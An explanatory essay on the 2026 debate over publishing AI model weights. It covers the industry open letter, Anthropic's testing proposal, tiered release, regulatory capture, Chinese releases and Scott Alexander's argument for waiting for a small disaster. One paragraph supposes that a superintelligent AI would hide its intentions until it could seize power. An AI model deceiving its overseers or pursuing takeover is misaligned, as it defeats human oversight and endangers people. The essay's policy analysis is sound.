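The argument about publishing weights intensified in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter against restrictions, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft's online copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.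 Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The letter concedes that nobody can control weights after release or easily trace modified versions. It argues that prohibition is the wrong response because "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities", and because more people can find and fix a model's weaknesses if they can inspect it. It also predicts that open models will lower prices, protect customers from dependence on one supplier and spread AI into factories, hospitals and farms. It says safety measures should respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

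A vetted defender can get comparable capabilities from a closed model, though Hugging Face's experience shows that refusals can make this unreliable in an emergency. The letter is more convincing about cost and independence, since open weights let a small firm adapt a model and keep using it whatever happens to the supplier. When Fable 5 was suspended in June, everyone who depended on it lost access, while anyone running a downloaded model could carry on.

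Anthropic replied three days later that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would barely hinder criminals. On this reasoning, such a ban fails the first part of the test because it restricts people other than those who cause the harm. Anthropic would instead keep powerful chips from China, stop large-scale efforts to train models on rivals' outputs, and require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

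Anthropic disputes the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. It worries most about biology, where it thinks a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years. But it wants tests to settle the question. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* similarly recommends regulating capability and risk instead of openness alone.

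The two sides are closer than the signatures suggest, because nobody in the exchange defended a blanket ban and supporters of open weights could accept a test that most models pass. Their disagreement about what should happen when a model fails is harder to resolve.

A closed model that fails the test can still be sold once stronger safeguards are added. An open-weight model may have no equivalent remedy, so the test could in effect ban the strongest open models. Anthropic hopes that training dangerous abilities into separable parts of a model will avoid this.

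Before measuring what a model can do, testers should strip out its refusals, give it tools and retrain it on relevant material, because an attacker with the weights could do the same. They should then compare the result with models people can already download. If the new model adds little, the developer should be free to publish the weights. If it adds a dangerous ability, the developer could hold the weights back while defenders prepare, and meanwhile offer the model as a supervised service.

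Even a careful test can misjudge a model. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, warns that nobody has reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and that any model passing a badly set threshold spreads worldwide. Excessive caution could also keep a useful model from millions of people, though a regulator can correct that mistake later. Doubtful cases therefore justify a short delay but not an indefinite one, so the tester should have to give reasons and a review date.

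*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing model weights in tiers, rather than choosing between fully open and fully closed, while investing in safeguards and in society's preparedness. For instance, a developer might first give the weights to laboratories that agree to guard them. That helps researchers examine the model, but each additional copy could be stolen.

### Who gains power from a restriction

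Every limit on access gives somebody the power to enforce it. Three companies already account for about 88 percent of American businesses' use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). The article's author works for Reflection, which signed the letter, and so has an interest in the argument. But the concern doesn't depend on that interest, because if a rule stops small firms from publishing models, their customers will have to rent from the companies that remain.

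Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, call this regulatory capture, meaning that established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that both companies stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open models. OpenAI signed the letter supporting open models a few days after the article appeared. A rule isn't wrong just because a company has an interest in it, but that interest is a good reason not to let the company write or mark the test.

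Some safeguards against regulatory capture are easy to put in place. The same test can apply to open and closed models, a public body can publish the standard for passing, and the state can pay for small developers' testing. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) objects to rules that penalise open systems for being open. A shared test would avoid that as long as it compared the harm each release could cause.

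### Rivals who release anyway

A limit achieves little if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one supplier controls an ability or only determines who can use it easily. This question became more pressing in the summer of 2026. By early July, three months after Mythos Preview appeared, the Chinese company Z.ai had a model, GLM 5.2, that was almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). On 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3, which within a day overtook Fable 5 on a widely watched test of building web pages. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July.

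These releases weaken the case for long American restrictions on the same abilities. They don't make a three-month restriction useless, since Mozilla and others were repairing software throughout that time. Open models still trail closed ones in hacking by several months, which is longer than most software makers need to issue a patch.

Hardware also still limits who can use the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing each in half a byte, a common form of compression, would take 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A criminal can rent those chips, but the rental company has a chance to notice. Some smaller models run on personal devices, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. People who use those models don't need to rent chips, so no rental company can notice misuse.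 Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, so that users have an alternative to Chinese ones. That would help honest users choose a safer model, but criminals could still choose less safe ones.

China might not keep releasing all its models openly. Its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a possible bar on publishing them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that officials found the risk of Kimi K3 acceptable, since Beijing could have stopped its release and didn't. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes an emerging approach that leaves basic models unrestricted, reviews frontier models and keeps the most sensitive ones in China. Some American advocates of tiered access want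 a very similar system.

In October China proposed export controls on AI technology. Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) treats the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights and considers what that would mean for other countries' control over their own AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. If it did, the start-ups and research institutes that adopted Chinese models to avoid depending on Silicon Valley would keep their existing copies but could lose access to the next version.

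Countries that want independence cannot get it just by downloading another country's models, because those models become outdated. The claim that rivals will release their models anyway is a prediction about governments that have not yet decided. Anthropic thinks China might join a testing agreement limited to biological weapons, since a pandemic would kill Chinese citizens too. If China did join, the claim would no longer hold for biological weapons, where it matters most.

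### Waiting for a small disaster

Scott Alexander is worried about AI and expects that open weights will eventually prove unsustainable, but he opposes spending effort on a ban now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, often too strongly, once one has begun. He concludes that people who fear a technology should campaign for early action only if waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

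Alexander thinks a superintelligent AI that wanted to seize power would hide its intentions until it could win, so early action is necessary against that threat. Hacking is different because if criminals use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, governments will act long before the internet collapses. And if defenders cope, society will have kept open models, which let people own their AI instead of renting it on a company's terms.

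Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, with less confidence. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack by people outside governments killed nobody. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have caused one casualty might cause two. He expects that to be enough to make governments panic and ban everything. He acknowledges that the strongest counterargument is that attempts are so rare and progress so fast that nobody may try anything between those two stages. But he expects AI to make attempts more frequent too, and thinks hacking alone will get people's attention.

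The chance of a warning depends heavily on the speed of progress. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. This rough calculation assumes that attempts occur at random, once every two years on average. If effectiveness doubles every four months, the nine doublings take three years, and the chance of no attempt in that time is about 22 percent. If effectiveness doubles every month, they take nine months, and the chance is about 69 percent. These rates are guesses, but even the slower rate of progress leaves a substantial risk of no warning.

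A warning may also come too late to use. Somebody who downloads a model might need a year to prepare an attack. If models become twice as helpful every four months, the newest ones published by the time of the attack would be eight times as helpful as the one the attacker used. A government could forbid the next release, but it could not recall the models already published. Alexander's approach therefore works much better for closed models, which a government can switch off, than for the open ones he is writing about.

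His view of how governments behave is only partly right. American officials acted within days when Amazon reported a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. But the response to the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which killed six people, did not prevent the 2001 attack, and the rule on ammonium nitrate that followed the Oklahoma City bombing was still unfinished 30 years later. The rise in AI-driven hacking in autumn 2026 is an early test of his prediction. By early December it had led to urgent warnings but no general ban on open weights.

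Alexander's patience is defensible for hacking, because the early disasters are likely to be survivable and defenders can fix much of what attackers exploit. His patience is much harder to defend for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because the first disaster could also be the worst. Mandatory testing of such models doesn't require the campaign for a ban that he thinks would fail. He accepts supporting policies that are good for other reasons and happen to burden open weights, and a test that applies equally to closed models is such a policy.

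Governments could also decide before a disaster how they would respond to one. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a terrorist attack that uses AI, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. A government could choose similar warning signs now and attach a specific response to each, such as a three-month hold on releasing the weights of new models with the relevant ability. That would cost almost nothing in advance and would give frightened officials a narrower option than a blanket ban.
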